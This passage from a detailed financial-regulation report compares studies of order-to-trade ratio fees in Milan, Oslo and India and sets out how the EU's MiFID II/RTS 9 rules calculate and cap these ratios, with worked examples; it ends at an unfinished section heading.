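| Turnover | Down about 10% | Down about 10% |

The falls in depth may be somewhat smaller than the table suggests. Friederich and Payne appear to have divided the estimated losses by the average depth of the comparison shares. Divided by the Italian shares' own depth before the fee, the losses in Milan are about 16% at the best prices and 22% over five levels. (They also equate the second loss with a whole day's turnover. This looks like an error in units, because the average company in the sample traded 30.7 million euros a day, and even the deepest Italian share in their pilot study had only about 404,000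 euros on offer at the best price.)

Depth can fall without the spread widening if enough firms still compete to offer the best price. An order behind the best price seldom trades, so it usually raises a firm's order-to-trade ratio. A firm that wants to lower its ratio will remove such orders first. In Canada, where the 2012 fee applied to every message regardless of the ratio, spreads did widen.

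Friederich and Payne conclude from the rise in price impact that the lost depth had been genuine. If the missing orders had always disappeared before anyone could trade with them, losing them would not have made prices move further after a trade. This finding bears on Consob's complaint that high-frequency traders gave a misleading impression of depth.

Before presenting their results, they mention another possible explanation. A fast firm can improve its ratio by accepting other traders' offers instead of leaving its own orders in the book. If such firms know more than the people they trade with, prices will move further after their trades. The high share of trading by high-frequency firms in April would fit this. If this explanation is right, the fall in depth would still be real, but price impact would be a weaker test of whether the lost orders had been useful.

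Friederich and Payne calculate that depth at the best prices fell by about 40% for the larger half of companies in the sample after the fee was introduced. The change for the smaller half was not statistically significant. Price impact rose by 0.68 basis points for the smaller companies and 0.20 for the larger ones. Perhaps trading firms still posted orders in smaller companies' shares but were slower to replace them after a trade.

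### Did the orders move elsewhere?

The fee did not apply on rival exchanges, chiefly the newly merged BATS and Chi-X, so firms could have moved their orders there. Milan's average share of trading in the 51 companies did fall, from 81.7% to 78.7%, while the main exchanges' share in the comparison companies stayed at about 66%. Milan's decline is only weakly statistically significant.

Friederich and Payne emphasise that depth also fell when they combined the order books of all exchanges. But they estimate that the combined loss was about 40% smaller than the loss in Milan alone, so orders on other exchanges may have replaced part of what Milan lost.

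They suggest two reasons why more did not move. Other exchanges may have taken their prices from Milan, so market makers could not quote confidently there when Milan's order book was thin. Or the same few firms may have made markets on all the exchanges and faced too little competition to have to replace the lost depth.

### How far to trust the result

Friederich and Payne's earlier results show how much the estimated effects depend on the comparison group. Their July 2012 pilot study for the Government Office for Science compared 64 Italian shares with 44 of the largest shares in Europe and had only three weeks of data after the fee. It found that Italian spreads widened by about 7% relative to the others and that quote changes rose by 15%. Their later study, which used matched companies and a longer period, found no such widening and found that quote changes fell. Only the fall in depth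 appeared in both studies, although the pilot estimated it at 5%.

Direct Edge, an American exchange, reported a similar problem. In June 2012, it began penalising firms that sent more than 100 messages per trade over a month, and it dropped the scheme at the end of August. According to the filing that Friederich and Payne quote, the exchange believed the scheme might have discouraged firms from posting orders at several price levels in less active securities. This also concerns orders behind the best price, but it is the exchange's impression after three months rather than a measurement.

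Any event that affected only Italy in April or May 2012 could still distort the comparison. The eurozone debt crisis was under way, and Italian companies were more exposed to it than German or Dutch ones. Friederich and Payne adjusted for each share's volatility, and they note that the Italian and European share indices moved closely together during those months. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because investors can worry more about one country's shares even when the indices move together.

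### A study that found no meaningful effect

In *Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading?*, Capelle-Blancard (2015) examined the same fee over three years and concluded that it had no meaningful impact on liquidity or volatility. The abstract of the published version (Capelle-Blancard, 2017) gives the same conclusion.

| | Friederich and Payne | Capelle-Blancard |
|---|---|---|
| Italian companies | 51, mostly large | 100, from large to small |
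| Comparison group | 51 individually matched companies from five countries | 120 German companies |
| Period | February to May 2012 | 2011 to 2013 |
| Data | Collected throughout each day, then averaged | One figure per day |
| Measures of trading conditions | Spread, depth, price impact, turnover | Spread, turnover, trading value per 1% change in price |

Both studies found no change in the spread. Capelle-Blancard did not measure depth, so he did not test the main Italian finding.

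His closest substitute for price impact is the amount of trading that accompanies a 1% change in a share's price over a day. For large companies, he estimates that the fee reduced this amount by 16 million euros, against an average of about 85 million over the whole period. That is a fall of almost a fifth, but it is not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 39 million to a rise of 7 million. With so much uncertainty, he could easily have failed to detect an effect as large as the one Friederich and Payne found.

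A daily measure is also likely to miss the kind of change they describe. If a trade empties the best price level and the book takes longer to refill, the next few trades will cost more, but the closing price may be the same as it would have been anyway.

The two studies disagree about turnover. Capelle-Blancard found no significant effect for large companies over the full period. When he limited the data to four months, as Friederich and Payne had done, he also found a fall in turnover, so he suspects the effect was temporary. Friederich and Payne report that their results were unchanged when they added two more months after the fee. These findings are compatible if the effect lasted at least four months and then faded, or if something else later increased Italian trading.

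Capelle-Blancard found that the value of trading in shares of mid-sized and small companies fell by about 24% relative to Germany, a statistically significant drop. He gives this result less weight because the number of shares traded, as a proportion of those available, did not fall significantly. A fall in Italian share prices could explain the difference, since the same number of shares would then be worth less.

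More surprisingly, Italian share prices became more volatile relative to German ones after the fee began, by all three of Capelle-Blancard's measures. One measure, an estimate of each day's variance based on recent price changes, rose by about a fifth of its average for large Italian companies. He calls the overall effect negligible because volatility fell by a similar amount after Italy began taxing share trading in 2013.

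It seems unwise to let one measure cancel out the other. The crisis could explain both changes, since it hit Italy harder than Germany in 2012 and later eased. Consob also reintroduced a strict ban on short selling (selling borrowed shares) on 23 July 2012, which affected Italian shares during the period he uses to measure the fee's effect. A three-year study is better at detecting lasting changes, but it also picks up more unrelated events.

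The German comparison has another weakness. Capelle-Blancard notes that Deutsche Börse, which runs the main German exchange, introduced a similar fee in 2012. If that fee also affected trading, comparing Italian shares with German ones would hide part of the Italian fee's effect. Friederich and Payne's sample has the same problem, but only some of its comparison companies were German.

Friederich and Payne's study is therefore the better guide to the fee's effect on market depth, though its exact percentages are less reliable. Neither study establishes whether the fee made prices more or less stable.

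### Why so small a fee mattered

A firm that paid the maximum every trading day would have owed about 250,000 euros a year. Friederich and Payne thought this was too little to explain the change in behaviour. They guess that the few firms concerned feared stricter rules. Consob had asked for the fee, and the exchange could easily have warned those firms privately that penalties would rise if their ratios stayed high, though Friederich and Payne have no direct evidence that it did. Capelle-Blancard mentions the related possibility that firms wanted to avoid the stigma of regularly exceeding the threshold.

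But the fee was large enough to matter for a firm that trades little. The firm in the earlier example pays 1,000 euros on 500 trades, or 2 euros per trade. The average trade in Friederich and Payne's Italian sample was worth about 5,800 euros, and the average spread was 13 basis points. A market maker who earns half the spread on such a trade receives about 3.80 euros, so the fee would take more than half of that. A firm that makes 11,000 trades a day would pay at most about 9 cents per trade, however high its order-to-trade ratio.

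Friederich and Payne think the firms with the highest ratios were probably the four that did 90% of the trading attributed to high-frequency traders. The firm with a ratio of 1,947 is unlikely to have been one of them. The four each averaged about 3% of all purchases and sales. Because every trade has both a buyer and a seller, each took part in almost 6% of trades, or roughly 11,000 a day in the 51 companies. A firm trading that much with a ratio of 1,947 would have entered more than 20 million orders a day, but all firms together changed the five best price levels in those companies only about 2.7 million times a day.

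Some of the seven firms above the threshold probably traded little, so the fee alone gave them a good reason to send fewer orders. Others may have been sending orders that were worth almost nothing to them. Before the fee, a firm had little reason to fix a program that did this, and even a charge of 1 cent might have prompted it to.

Fear of regulation is a more plausible motive for any large firm in the group. Because of the cap, such a firm could have paid 1,000 euros a day and sent as many orders as before. April's fees totaled about 4,000 euros, or four maximum daily bills, so few firms did this. A large firm that gave up orders worth much more than 9 cents per trade must have been worried about something besides the fee.

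The Italian result is harder to apply elsewhere because the same charge might have had much less effect on an exchange whose regulator showed no interest. In Norway, a fee with a different design had no detectable effect on liquidity.

### The 2013 tax on cancelled orders

A law of December 2012 imposed stricter rules, introducing a tax on high-frequency orders along with a broader tax on share purchases. Capelle-Blancard, who describes the law in detail, dates the high-frequency tax to March 2013 for shares and September 2013 for derivatives, whereas Friederich and Payne give October 2013.

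The rate was 0.02% of the value of orders that an algorithm generated automatically. It applied if a firm's cancellations and changes were too frequent in one security on one day, that is, if

(orders cancelled + orders changed) / (orders entered + orders changed)

exceeded 60%. A firm that enters 1,000 orders, changes 200 and cancels 700 has a ratio of 900 to 1,200, or 75%, and owes the tax. On an order for 5,000 euros, the tax is 1 euro, a hundred times the exchange's lowest charge.

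The threshold was also far stricter than the exchange's. A firm that enters 1,000 orders and changes none of them can cancel only 600 before the tax applies. If each of the other 400 trades once, the firm has made 2.5 orders per trade, whereas the exchange allowed 100. Ordinary market makers could not stay within such a limit, and the law exempted them, at least from the broader tax.

Nobody has isolated the effect of the tax on orders. It began together with a tax on purchases of 0.12% for trades on an exchange and 0.22% for private trades. Both taxes applied only to shares of companies worth more than 500 million euros, so either could have caused any change in those shares.

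The 500 million euro cutoff allows a comparison between Italian companies that faced the same crisis. Capelle-Blancard found no significant difference in liquidity between companies just above and just below the cutoff in the six months after March 2013. In a separate comparison, spreads on the shares of taxed mid-sized companies widened by 0.09 percentage points relative to those of smaller Italian companies after Italy extended the taxes to derivatives. That is nearly a quarter of the mid-sized companies' average spread, but a comparison with German shares shows no such widening.

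The clearest change was in private trades between firms. The value of these trades in Italian shares fell by 80% in the year after March 2013, from 445 billion euros to 88 billion, while in German shares it fell by 8%. Capelle-Blancard attributes the Italian fall to the higher tax rate on private trades, which is unrelated to order cancellations. He did not measure how many orders firms cancelled before and after the tax.

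## Norway and India: fees with different designs

The Oslo stock exchange began charging for high order-to-trade ratios five months after Milan, but it exempted most of the orders that help other traders. Those exemptions appear to have protected liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price. India's largest exchange has had two order-to-trade fees, and their results seem to point the opposite way. The first fee applied to every order and improved liquidity, while the later one applied to only some orders and had little effect.

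### What Oslo counted

From 1 September 2012, the Oslo exchange charged traders 0.05 kroner, a little under one euro cent, for each message above 70 per executed order. It measured the ratio over a month, so several quiet days could offset a hectic one.

*Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2017) describes broad exemptions. A message counted only if, within a second of entering or last changing an order, a trader cancelled it or made its price or quantity less attractive. Orders left unchanged for longer did not count, nor did changes that improved the price or quantity, or orders that had to trade at once or lapse.

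The exchange also limited which trades could lower the ratio. An order that filled in several pieces counted as one executed order, and an order that traded for less than 500 kroner did not count. Without these rules, a firm could have used tiny trades to earn free messages.

These rules greatly reduce a market maker's ratio. In the first section's example, a market maker sent 122 messages per trade when a market order arrived every two minutes, which is well above 70. But when the firm moves both of its prices up or down together, one of the two changes improves on the old price, so Oslo ignores half of the messages. Oslo counts the other half only when they come within a second of the previous change, which about 40% do if price changes arrive at random. The firm's ratio on Oslo's count is therefore about 24.

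Quote-stuffing orders get no such relief, because they disappear within milliseconds. Jørgensen and colleagues expect the fee also to catch traders who exploit price differences between exchanges, since their orders neither last nor improve the price. That seems doubtful, because these traders want to trade at once or not at all, and the Oslo exchange exempts orders of that type.

The exchange chose this design itself. In its press release, it said that growing data volumes forced everyone to pay for more bandwidth and equipment, but its chief executive, Bente Landsnes, added that high order activity was not necessarily bad for the market. Jørgensen and colleagues compare the fee to a road congestion charge, which is meant more to move drivers out of the rush hour than to raise money.

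### Small changes in Oslo

Jørgensen and colleagues examined 119 shares. They counted all messages, including exempt ones, to compare ratios before and after the fee.

| Average | Sept.–Nov. 2011 | Jan.–May 2012 | Sept.–Nov. 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per trade | 24.4 | 17.3 | 16.7 |
| Depth at the best prices (thousand kroner) | 200 | 267 | 291 |
| Spread | 3.43% | 2.84% | 2.82% |
| Volatility | 0.81% | 0.60% | 0.51% |

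Trading conditions were better after the fee than before it, but they had already been improving. Most of the fall in the order-to-trade ratio also came before the exchange announced the fee on 25 May 2012. The further drop from 17.3 to 16.7 is too small to distinguish from chance.

Jørgensen and colleagues used difference-in-differences to separate the fee's effect from the trend. They compared two groups of shares in May and September: those whose daily ratio had exceeded 50 at some point between January and April, and those whose ratio had not. The ratio fell by about 11 more in the first group, but this difference was not statistically significant. The changes in spread, depth and volatility were not significant either.

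In the estimate that adjusts for volatility and share price as well as company size, depth in the high-ratio shares fell by 48,000 kroner relative to the others, about a sixth of the average. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 148,000 kroner to a rise of 52,000. Friederich and Payne estimate that depth at the best prices fell by 20% in Italy, so the Oslo study could have missed an effect of the same size.

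A comparison with other exchanges gives more support to the view that the fee did no harm. Many Norwegian shares also trade in Stockholm or London. Between May and September, spreads in Oslo narrowed by 0.09 percentage points relative to those on each share's largest rival exchange, a weakly significant change, and Oslo's relative depth did not fall. Its part in setting prices also stayed about the same. If market makers had moved their orders to escape the fee, Oslo should have lost ground. (This would not reveal a market maker who cut back everywhere.)

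The evidence that individual traders responded is weak. In May, Jørgensen and colleagues found 64 cases in which a trader's ratio in one share was above 50. By September, those ratios had fallen by 36% on average, while the ratios in the other 2,311 cases had risen by 54%. But cases selected for an unusually high ratio in one month tend to have a lower one later, with or without a fee. A better test is whether traders with high ratios in early September reduced them before the month ended. Their average ratio fell by 3%, and the median change was zero.

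The exchange also shortened its trading day in September, closing at 16:20 instead of 17:20, which removed an hour when Oslo and New York were both open. Some of the largest Norwegian companies trade in both cities, so message traffic in their shares might have changed for this reason alone.

By May 2017, no trader had paid the fee. Jørgensen and colleagues regard this as a success because some traders had ratios far above 70 before the fee began, the highest being 944. However, that figure covers one trader's messages in one share and includes messages exempt from the fee. The exchange appears to have calculated a single ratio for each trader, so even this trader may never have been near the limit. Oslo's fee did no visible harm, but it may have changed very little.

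### India's fee on every order

In 2009, the National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) noticed that some members were sending large numbers of futures and options orders that rarely resulted in trades. In a circular, NSE complained that these "unproductive orders" were delaying everyone else's. From 1 October, it charged members 1 paisa (a hundredth of a rupee) for each order above 100 per trade. The rate rose to 2 paise above 250 and 3 paise above 500. NSE calculated the ratio daily for each member and exempted nobody.

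In *When is the Order to Trade fee effective?*, Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas studied how the fee affected single-stock futures, which are futures on one company's shares. They could not use the same companies' shares as a comparison group because traders might have moved their orders there, so they matched 39 companies that had futures with 39 similar companies that did not. They then compared the first group's futures with the second group's shares over the three months before and after the fee.

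The order-to-trade ratio in futures fell by 4.2 from an average of 25.8. Trading became cheaper, as spreads narrowed by about 30% and depth increased by about 15%. Prices also became less volatile, though over short periods they seemed to reflect new information a little more slowly.

Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the improvement to less adverse selection. They found that the price moved less against traders with waiting orders in the five minutes after a trade. This loss fell 1.8 times as much for firms trading with their own money, which include market makers, as for the mixed group of small investors and private fund managers. The firms trading with their own money also left their orders in the system about a third longer than before.

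Congestion could explain this, since fewer useless orders would let market makers withdraw outdated offers sooner. But Aggarwal and colleagues did not measure delays and call this explanation a conjecture.

NSE also cut its trading charges on the day the fee began. Business Standard (2009) reported that the charge on futures and options fell from 2 rupees per 100,000 rupees traded to between 1.75 and 1.90. The cut is unlikely to have caused the improvement, because it was worth at most 0.025 basis points while the spread fell by 5.8 basis points, and because NSE lowered its charges on shares too.

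A more serious problem is that futures and shares are different markets and might have changed differently even without the fee. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this by charting the months before October, but their charts compare the two groups' shares and do not show whether the futures had been moving in line with the comparison shares.

### The fee with exemptions

The second fee came from the national regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI). Algorithms' share of trading was growing quickly, from 20% in 2010 to 55–60% in 2013, and SEBI wanted exchanges to discourage algorithms from sending excessive orders. NSE's *Levy of charges for High Order to Trade Ratio* (2012) charged members from 2 July 2012 if their algorithms sent 50 or more orders per trade.

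This threshold was half the earlier one, but the fee did not apply to orders within 1% of the last traded price or to designated market makers. SEBI wanted to avoid driving away offers near the best price. Aggarwal and colleagues repeated their study with 41 pairs of companies.

| Futures | Before the 2009 fee | Change | Before the 2012 fee | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders per trade | 25.8 | −4.2 | 69.4 | +7.7 (not significant) |
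| Spread (basis points) | 19 | −5.8 | 17 | −4.1 |
| Depth at the best prices | | +15% | | +9% (not significant) |
| Volatility | 14.5% | −3.5 points | 13.8% | −2.8 points |

Traders did respond to the second fee. In futures, the proportion of orders more than 1% from the last price fell by 13 percentage points. The overall ratio did not fall, which suggests that traders moved orders inside the exempt range instead of sending fewer.

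Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the second fee had little effect on liquidity, but the table is less clear. Spreads and volatility both fell significantly, and the estimated rise in depth is more than half as large as in 2009. The estimate for the order-to-trade ratio is too imprecise to rule out a fall of 15 orders per trade, which would be a larger proportional drop than in 2009.

The fee's effect is also hard to measure in the 2012 sample because many of the futures in it were about to stop trading, although Aggarwal and colleagues adjusted for this. Three weeks after the fee began, SEBI announced stricter conditions for companies to have futures, and 23 of the 41 companies in the sample no longer met them. Their existing contracts traded until September.

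### Why the lessons seem to conflict

Oslo's fee and India's second fee are more alike than they first appear. Both had broad exemptions, and neither had a clear effect on total messages or depth. That result looks harmless in Oslo compared with the damage seen in Milan, but disappointing in India, where an earlier fee had done better. It is harder to explain why a fee on all orders seems to have helped in India and hurt in Italy, even though both exchanges calculated the ratio daily for each member and began charging at 100 orders per trade.

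One possible reason is that NSE had about 98% of Indian trading in share derivatives, so market makers had no comparable exchange to move to. But spreads widened in Canada, where market makers could not avoid the fee by switching exchanges because it applied to all of them. And Indian traders could avoid the fee by trading the shares instead of the derivatives. The order-to-trade ratio in those shares rose by a quarter, from a low level, and their depth at the best prices increased by about 22%.

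Which traders send the most messages probably matters more. In India, the order-to-trade ratio clearly fell only for the group that included small investors and private fund managers, which sent a third of all algorithmic orders. In Canada, many of the heaviest senders seem to have been market makers, and adverse selection rose after the fee. Market makers may benefit from a fee that mainly removes other traders' useless orders. The Indian evidence for this is incomplete, however, because the ratio also appears to have fallen for own-account firms, though that estimate is less certain.

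The fee was also much smaller in India relative to what market makers earned. A firm with 200 orders per trade would have paid 1 rupee per trade if NSE charged only for the excess. A market maker could earn over 200 rupees from the spread on a futures contract, which was worth about 250,000 rupees. In Milan, a firm with the same ratio owed 1 euro per trade before the daily cap, while half the spread on an average trade was worth about 3.80 euros. India's fee was therefore too low to discourage useful orders, though it might have discouraged worthless ones. Some members may also have responded simply because NSE had described their conduct as "system abuse".

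Congestion is another plausible explanation. NSE introduced its first fee because its systems were slowing down, so removing messages could help everyone immediately. Canada's regulator, by contrast, was dividing a bill, and SEBI was worried about algorithms in general. If an exchange has spare capacity, reducing messages helps other traders much less.

The studies also covered different companies. The largest Indian companies all had futures, so Aggarwal and colleagues found few matches for them and dropped most of them from the sample. In Italy, the loss of depth was concentrated in the larger companies. So a fee might have the same effects in both countries and still appear to help in one study and hurt in the other.

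The exemptions also cover different orders. Suppose a firm enters 6,000 orders at the best price and cancels them within 50 milliseconds. India's second fee excludes them because they are close to the last price, whereas Oslo counts every one. If the firm instead places the orders 2% away and leaves them for a minute, India counts them and Oslo does not. Oslo's exemption is better suited to stopping quote stuffing. India's protects market makers who have to cancel quickly, but it also protects anyone who floods the book near the best price.

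The cases are too few and too different to establish which feature was decisive. The most convincing account is that a fee on all orders helps when systems are congested and the excess messages come from traders other than market makers. When market makers send most of the messages, exemptions are safer, though the fee may achieve little.

### India's rules since 2012

SEBI made the fee stricter in 2013. NSE's *Levy of charges for High Order to Trade Ratio* (2013) doubled the rates, to 2 paise per order at ratios of 50 or more and 10 paise at ratios of 250 or more. A member whose ratio exceeded 500 could also be barred from trading for the first 15 minutes of the next trading day.

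By July 2020, the fee covered shares as well as derivatives. NSE's *High Order to Trade Ratio (OTR)* (2020) set a top rate of 25 paise for ratios of 2,000 or more, and imposed a 15-minute ban on members who reached that level on three days out of thirty. The exempt range had shrunk by then to 0.75% of the last traded price. New orders, changes and cancellations count towards the ratio, according to Lawrbit's *High Order to Trade Ratio* (2025).

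That range was too narrow for cheap options. If an option last traded at 10 rupees, an order had to be within 7.5 paise of that price to be exempt, but a small move in the underlying share can change the option's value by far more. SEBI's *Revision of Order-to-Trade Ratio (OTR) framework* (2026) widened the range for share options to 40% of the last price or 20 rupees, whichever is larger. The change took effect on 6 April 2026.

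For the 10-rupee option, every order up to 30 rupees is now exempt. For an option at 100 rupees, the exempt range has widened from 99.25–100.75 to 60–140. SEBI also exempted algorithmic orders that designated market makers send for market making. A circular from the smaller exchange MSEI confirms that the 0.75% range still applies to shares and futures.

An options trader can now send many orders at ordinary prices without paying the ratio fee. The fee therefore does little against quote stuffing in options, but NSE has a separate penalty for that. NSE calculates the penalty daily for each combination of algorithm and dealer, so a firm cannot use its other programs' trades to hide a troublesome one.

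### The four countries compared

The Canadian results below come from Malinova and colleagues and from Korajczyk and Murphy, and the Italian ones from Friederich and Payne.

| | Canada, 2012 | Italy, 2012 | Norway, 2012 | India, 2009 | India, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed by | Regulator | Exchange, at the regulator's request | Exchange | Exchange | Exchange, at the regulator's direction |
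| Main purpose | Recover supervision costs | Curb high ratios | Reduce unnecessary orders | Relieve overloaded systems | Deter floods of algorithmic orders |
| Period | Month | Day | Month | Day | Day |
| Free allowance | None | 100 orders per trade | 70 messages per executed order | 100 orders per trade | Below 50 algorithmic orders per trade |
| Left out of the count | Nothing | Changes and cancellations | Orders unchanged for over a second; improvements; orders that trade at once or lapse | Nothing | Orders within 1% of the last price; market makers; manual orders |
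| Messages or ratio | Messages down about 30% | Ratio down sharply | Ratio down, but perhaps not because of the fee | Ratio down 16% | No clear change |
| Spread | Up 9% to 13% | No significant change | No significant change | Down about 30% | Down about 24% |
| Depth or cost of large orders | Largest orders cheaper | Depth down 20% at the best prices | No significant change in depth | Depth up about 15% | No significant change in depth |

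## The European Union's order-to-trade ratio rule

Individual exchanges and national regulators introduced the fees in Milan, Oslo and India. In January 2018, the European Union began requiring electronic exchanges in all its member states to limit the order-to-trade ratio. EU law prescribes in detail how to calculate the ratio but lets each exchange choose the maximum, and some set it so high that a firm could hardly reach it.

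### Two ratios for each instrument

The limit comes from Article 48 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2020) quotes the relevant paragraph, which requires exchanges to have systems that limit the ratio of unexecuted orders to transactions. They must also be able to slow down the flow of orders when their systems are close to capacity. (ESMA is the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates the national regulators.)

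The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566* (2017), usually called RTS 9, sets out the method. It applies to exchanges and other electronic trading platforms, which EU law together calls trading venues. It exempts voice trading, where people agree deals by speaking.

At least once per trading session, which is usually a day, a venue must calculate two ratios for each member in each instrument, such as a share, a bond or a futures contract:

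(total number of orders / total number of transactions) − 1

(total volume of orders / total volume of transactions) − 1

A member exceeds the maximum if either ratio is above its limit. Subtracting one leaves only the orders that did not trade. A member that enters 20 orders and trades on all of them has a ratio of 0, and one that enters 60 and trades on 20 has a ratio of 2.

Milan's fee let a firm offset many orders in one share with trades in others, but RTS 9 treats each instrument separately. The European Commission's stated reason is to keep the ratio from causing excessive volatility in any one instrument. RTS 9 also rules out Oslo's method of averaging over a month, because the calculation period cannot be longer than a session.

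### What counts as an order

RTS 9 defines an order as any message that enters, changes or cancels an order or a quote. A quote here means a pair of orders, one to buy and one to sell. An annex sets how many orders each kind of instruction counts as.

| Instruction | Counts as |
|---|---|
| Enter or cancel a limit order | 1 |
| Change a limit order | 2 |
| Order that must trade at once or lapse | 1, or 2 if it is cancelled |
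| Enter or cancel a quote | 2 |
| Change a quote | 4 |
| Two linked orders, where a trade in one removes the other | 2 to enter or cancel, 4 to change |
| Stop order, which stays inactive until the price reaches a set level | 1 |
| Pegged order, which follows the best price automatically | 1 |
| Order that combines several contracts, such as an options strategy | 1 |

A change to an order counts double because the European Commission treats it as a cancellation followed by a new order. A firm therefore gains nothing by changing an order rather than cancelling and replacing it, whereas CME Group's scoring system rewards firms for changing orders instead. The market maker in the first section's model sent 62 messages per trade, which would give it a ratio of about 122 under RTS 9.

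The count includes only instructions that the firm sends. If a firm pegs a buy order to the best price and that price moves 500 times, the exchange changes the order each time, but the order still counts as 1. If the firm's own program made the same 500 changes, they would add 1,000 to the count. The exchange has to update its order book and data feed in both cases, so the count is only a rough measure of the load on its systems.

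RTS 9 also does not count cancellations that follow an auction, a lost connection or the use of a kill function. A kill function withdraws a firm's orders in an emergency, and without this exemption, a firm with a faulty program might hesitate to use it because the cancellations could push the firm over its maximum ratio.

The annex has no entry for some types of order, so a venue must use the entry for the most similar type. It is also inconsistent about changes. Under its column heading, each submission, modification or cancellation counts as one order, but the entry for changing a limit order is 2. The Federation of European Securities Exchanges reported that some venues counted a reduction in an order's volume as one order and others as two, so a firm that reduces an order ten times adds 10 to its count on one venue and 20 on another. Counting a reduction as one makes sense if the order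 keeps its place in the queue, since it has not really left the book.

### A session with 4,020 counted messages

Suppose a market maker enters a quote in one share in the morning, changes it 1,004 times and withdraws it at the close. It has sent 1,006 messages, but the venue counts

2 + (1,004 × 4) + 2 = 4,020

Each version of the quote offers to buy about 500 shares and to sell about 500, and all the versions together add up to 1,000,000 shares. Twenty of the orders trade, for 10,000 shares in total. The two ratios are

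4,020 / 20 − 1 = 200

1,000,000 / 10,000 − 1 = 99

If the venue has set a maximum of 150 for both ratios, the firm has exceeded it by number but not by volume, and exceeding either maximum is a breach. With the same order count, the firm would have needed at least 27 trades instead of 20 to stay within the limit. If the venue had counted each message once, the ratio by number would have been 49.

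The ratio by volume is uncertain because RTS 9 specifies the units, such as the number of shares or the face value of bonds, but not how to add up the volume of an order that a firm changes many times. The figure of 1,000,000 includes the shares in each new version of the quote. Because the definition of an order includes cancellations, a venue might also add the shares in each version that the firm withdrew. The total would then be about 2,000,000 and the ratio about 199, so the firm would fail both tests.

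The ratio by volume is more useful against someone who enters a few very large orders. The manipulator in the first section cancelled three orders to sell 2,000 shares each. If that manipulator bought 100 shares, the ratio is 6 by number and 60 by volume. The ratio by volume is more suspicious, but it is still far below 150.

### When a member makes no trades

If a member enters orders in an instrument and none of them trade, both formulas divide by zero. RTS 9 has no rule for this case. It must be common, because many instruments hardly trade and a firm's trades in one instrument do not count toward its ratio in another.

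Read literally, the formulas would put any such member in breach, even one with a single unfilled order from a small investor. A venue could avoid this by ignoring sessions without trades, but then a firm could send a million orders and escape the limit by making sure none of them traded.

Nasdaq's 2012 fee treated a firm without trades as if it had made one. This method works fairly well for the European ratio by number. A firm with one unfilled order and no trades gets a ratio of 0, and a firm with 4,020 counted messages and no trades gets 4,019. The method works badly for the ratio by volume, because the venue has to invent a size for the imaginary trade. If it assumes one share, a firm with a single unfilled order for 1,000 shares gets a ratio of 999.

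A better solution is to apply the maximum ratio only to members whose orders exceed a minimum number or volume. The floor in Eurex's fee has a similar effect.

### Germany's 2013 law

Germany had introduced a legal duty of this kind almost five years earlier. The Bundestag passed the High-Frequency Trading Act on 28 February 2013, according to *High-frequency trading* (2013), a notice from BaFin, the German financial regulator. The Act took effect in May, but exchanges and traders had until December to comply with its requirements on order-to-trade ratios and excessive use of exchange systems (FIA, *Regulating Automated Trading*, 2014). Eurex introduced its fee on excess messages that December.

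For each instrument, the Act required traders to keep an appropriate ratio over a month between the orders they entered, changed or cancelled and the trades they made. It did not specify what ratio was appropriate, although this depended partly on the instrument's liquidity.

Eurex argued in *Diskussionsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Vermeidung von Gefahren und Missbräuchen im Hochfrequenzhandel*, its comment on the government's draft law, that counting only new orders was not enough to define a meaningful ratio or fee. It also proposed letting an exchange suspend a member for up to six months for failing to keep to the ratio, and expel a member that failed repeatedly.

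The German rule places the duty on the trader, while MiFID II places it on the exchange. The German rule is also more lenient because it measures the ratio over a month rather than a day. Suppose the highest acceptable ratio is 150, and a firm makes 100 trades a day in one share. On 20 days of the month it has 5,100 counted messages and a ratio of 50. On one other day it has 80,100 and a ratio of 800. Its ratio for the whole month is about 86, so it meets a monthly limit even though it exceeded a daily one.

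Some traders have to satisfy both a duty of their own and the exchange's limit. Austria's Stock Exchange Act of 2018 imposes a monthly duty on traders (*§ 12 Börsegesetz*), much like Germany's, and also requires the exchange to limit the ratio (*§ 11 Börsegesetz Algorithmischer Handel*). Germany also kept its provision when it adapted its law to MiFID II, as the table of contents in Norton Rose Fulbright's *Börsengesetz* shows.

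### The maximums that venues chose

In 2020, ESMA reported the results of a questionnaire about the maximums that venues had set. The range was enormous.

| Member | Limit | By number | By volume (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market makers | Highest | 5,000,000 | 125,000,000,000 |
| Market makers | Lowest | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Others | Highest | 5,000 | 125,000,000 |
| Others | Lowest | 50 | 1,000 |

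The figures by volume are hard to interpret. A ratio has no unit, so it cannot be in euros, and RTS 9 measures share volume by the number of shares, not their value. Some venues may have reported the largest value of orders they accept instead of a ratio. The figures by number are easier to interpret. Among these, the highest maximum is 500 times the lowest for market makers and 100 times the lowest for other members.

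The firm in the worked session had a ratio of 200. As a market maker, it would have been within the limit on every venue in the survey, because the lowest limit for market makers was 10,000. Otherwise, it would have breached the limit on the strictest venue but been well within it on the most generous one.

At the highest maximum, a market maker with a single trade could have 5 million counted messages in one instrument, or 163 a second throughout an 8.5-hour day. With 20 trades, it could have about 3,270 a second. A limit this high might catch a badly malfunctioning program, but it would not restrain anyone else.

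Several venues based their maximum ratios on past trading, and some also considered the capacity of their systems. Most applied the same maximum to all their instruments instead of setting one for each asset class, such as shares or bonds. This works poorly for a venue that lists both popular shares and rarely traded products, because a maximum suitable for the rarely traded products will be far too loose for the popular shares.

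One venue raised its maximum for market makers from 150,000 to 500,000 after more of them exceeded it in securitised derivatives. These are products such as warrants, which banks issue and whose value depends on another asset. Suppose a market maker changes its quote in a warrant once a second for 8.5 hours and makes one trade. Its ratio is about 122,000. If the underlying share becomes more active and the firm changes its quote twice a second, the ratio rises to about 245,000. Nothing improper has happened, so raising the maximum may well have been right. It does mean that the venue adjusted the limit to fit the traffic, not the other way round. (Another venue was preparing to lower its limits.)

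Most venues told ESMA that members had rarely or never exceeded the maximums in 2019. As with Nasdaq's fee, this could mean either that the limits worked or that they were too loose to matter. FESE's response to ESMA supports both explanations. FESE said that firms often monitored their own messages to avoid a breach, but also that venues set the maximums to penalise outliers without affecting regular trading.

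### What happens after a breach

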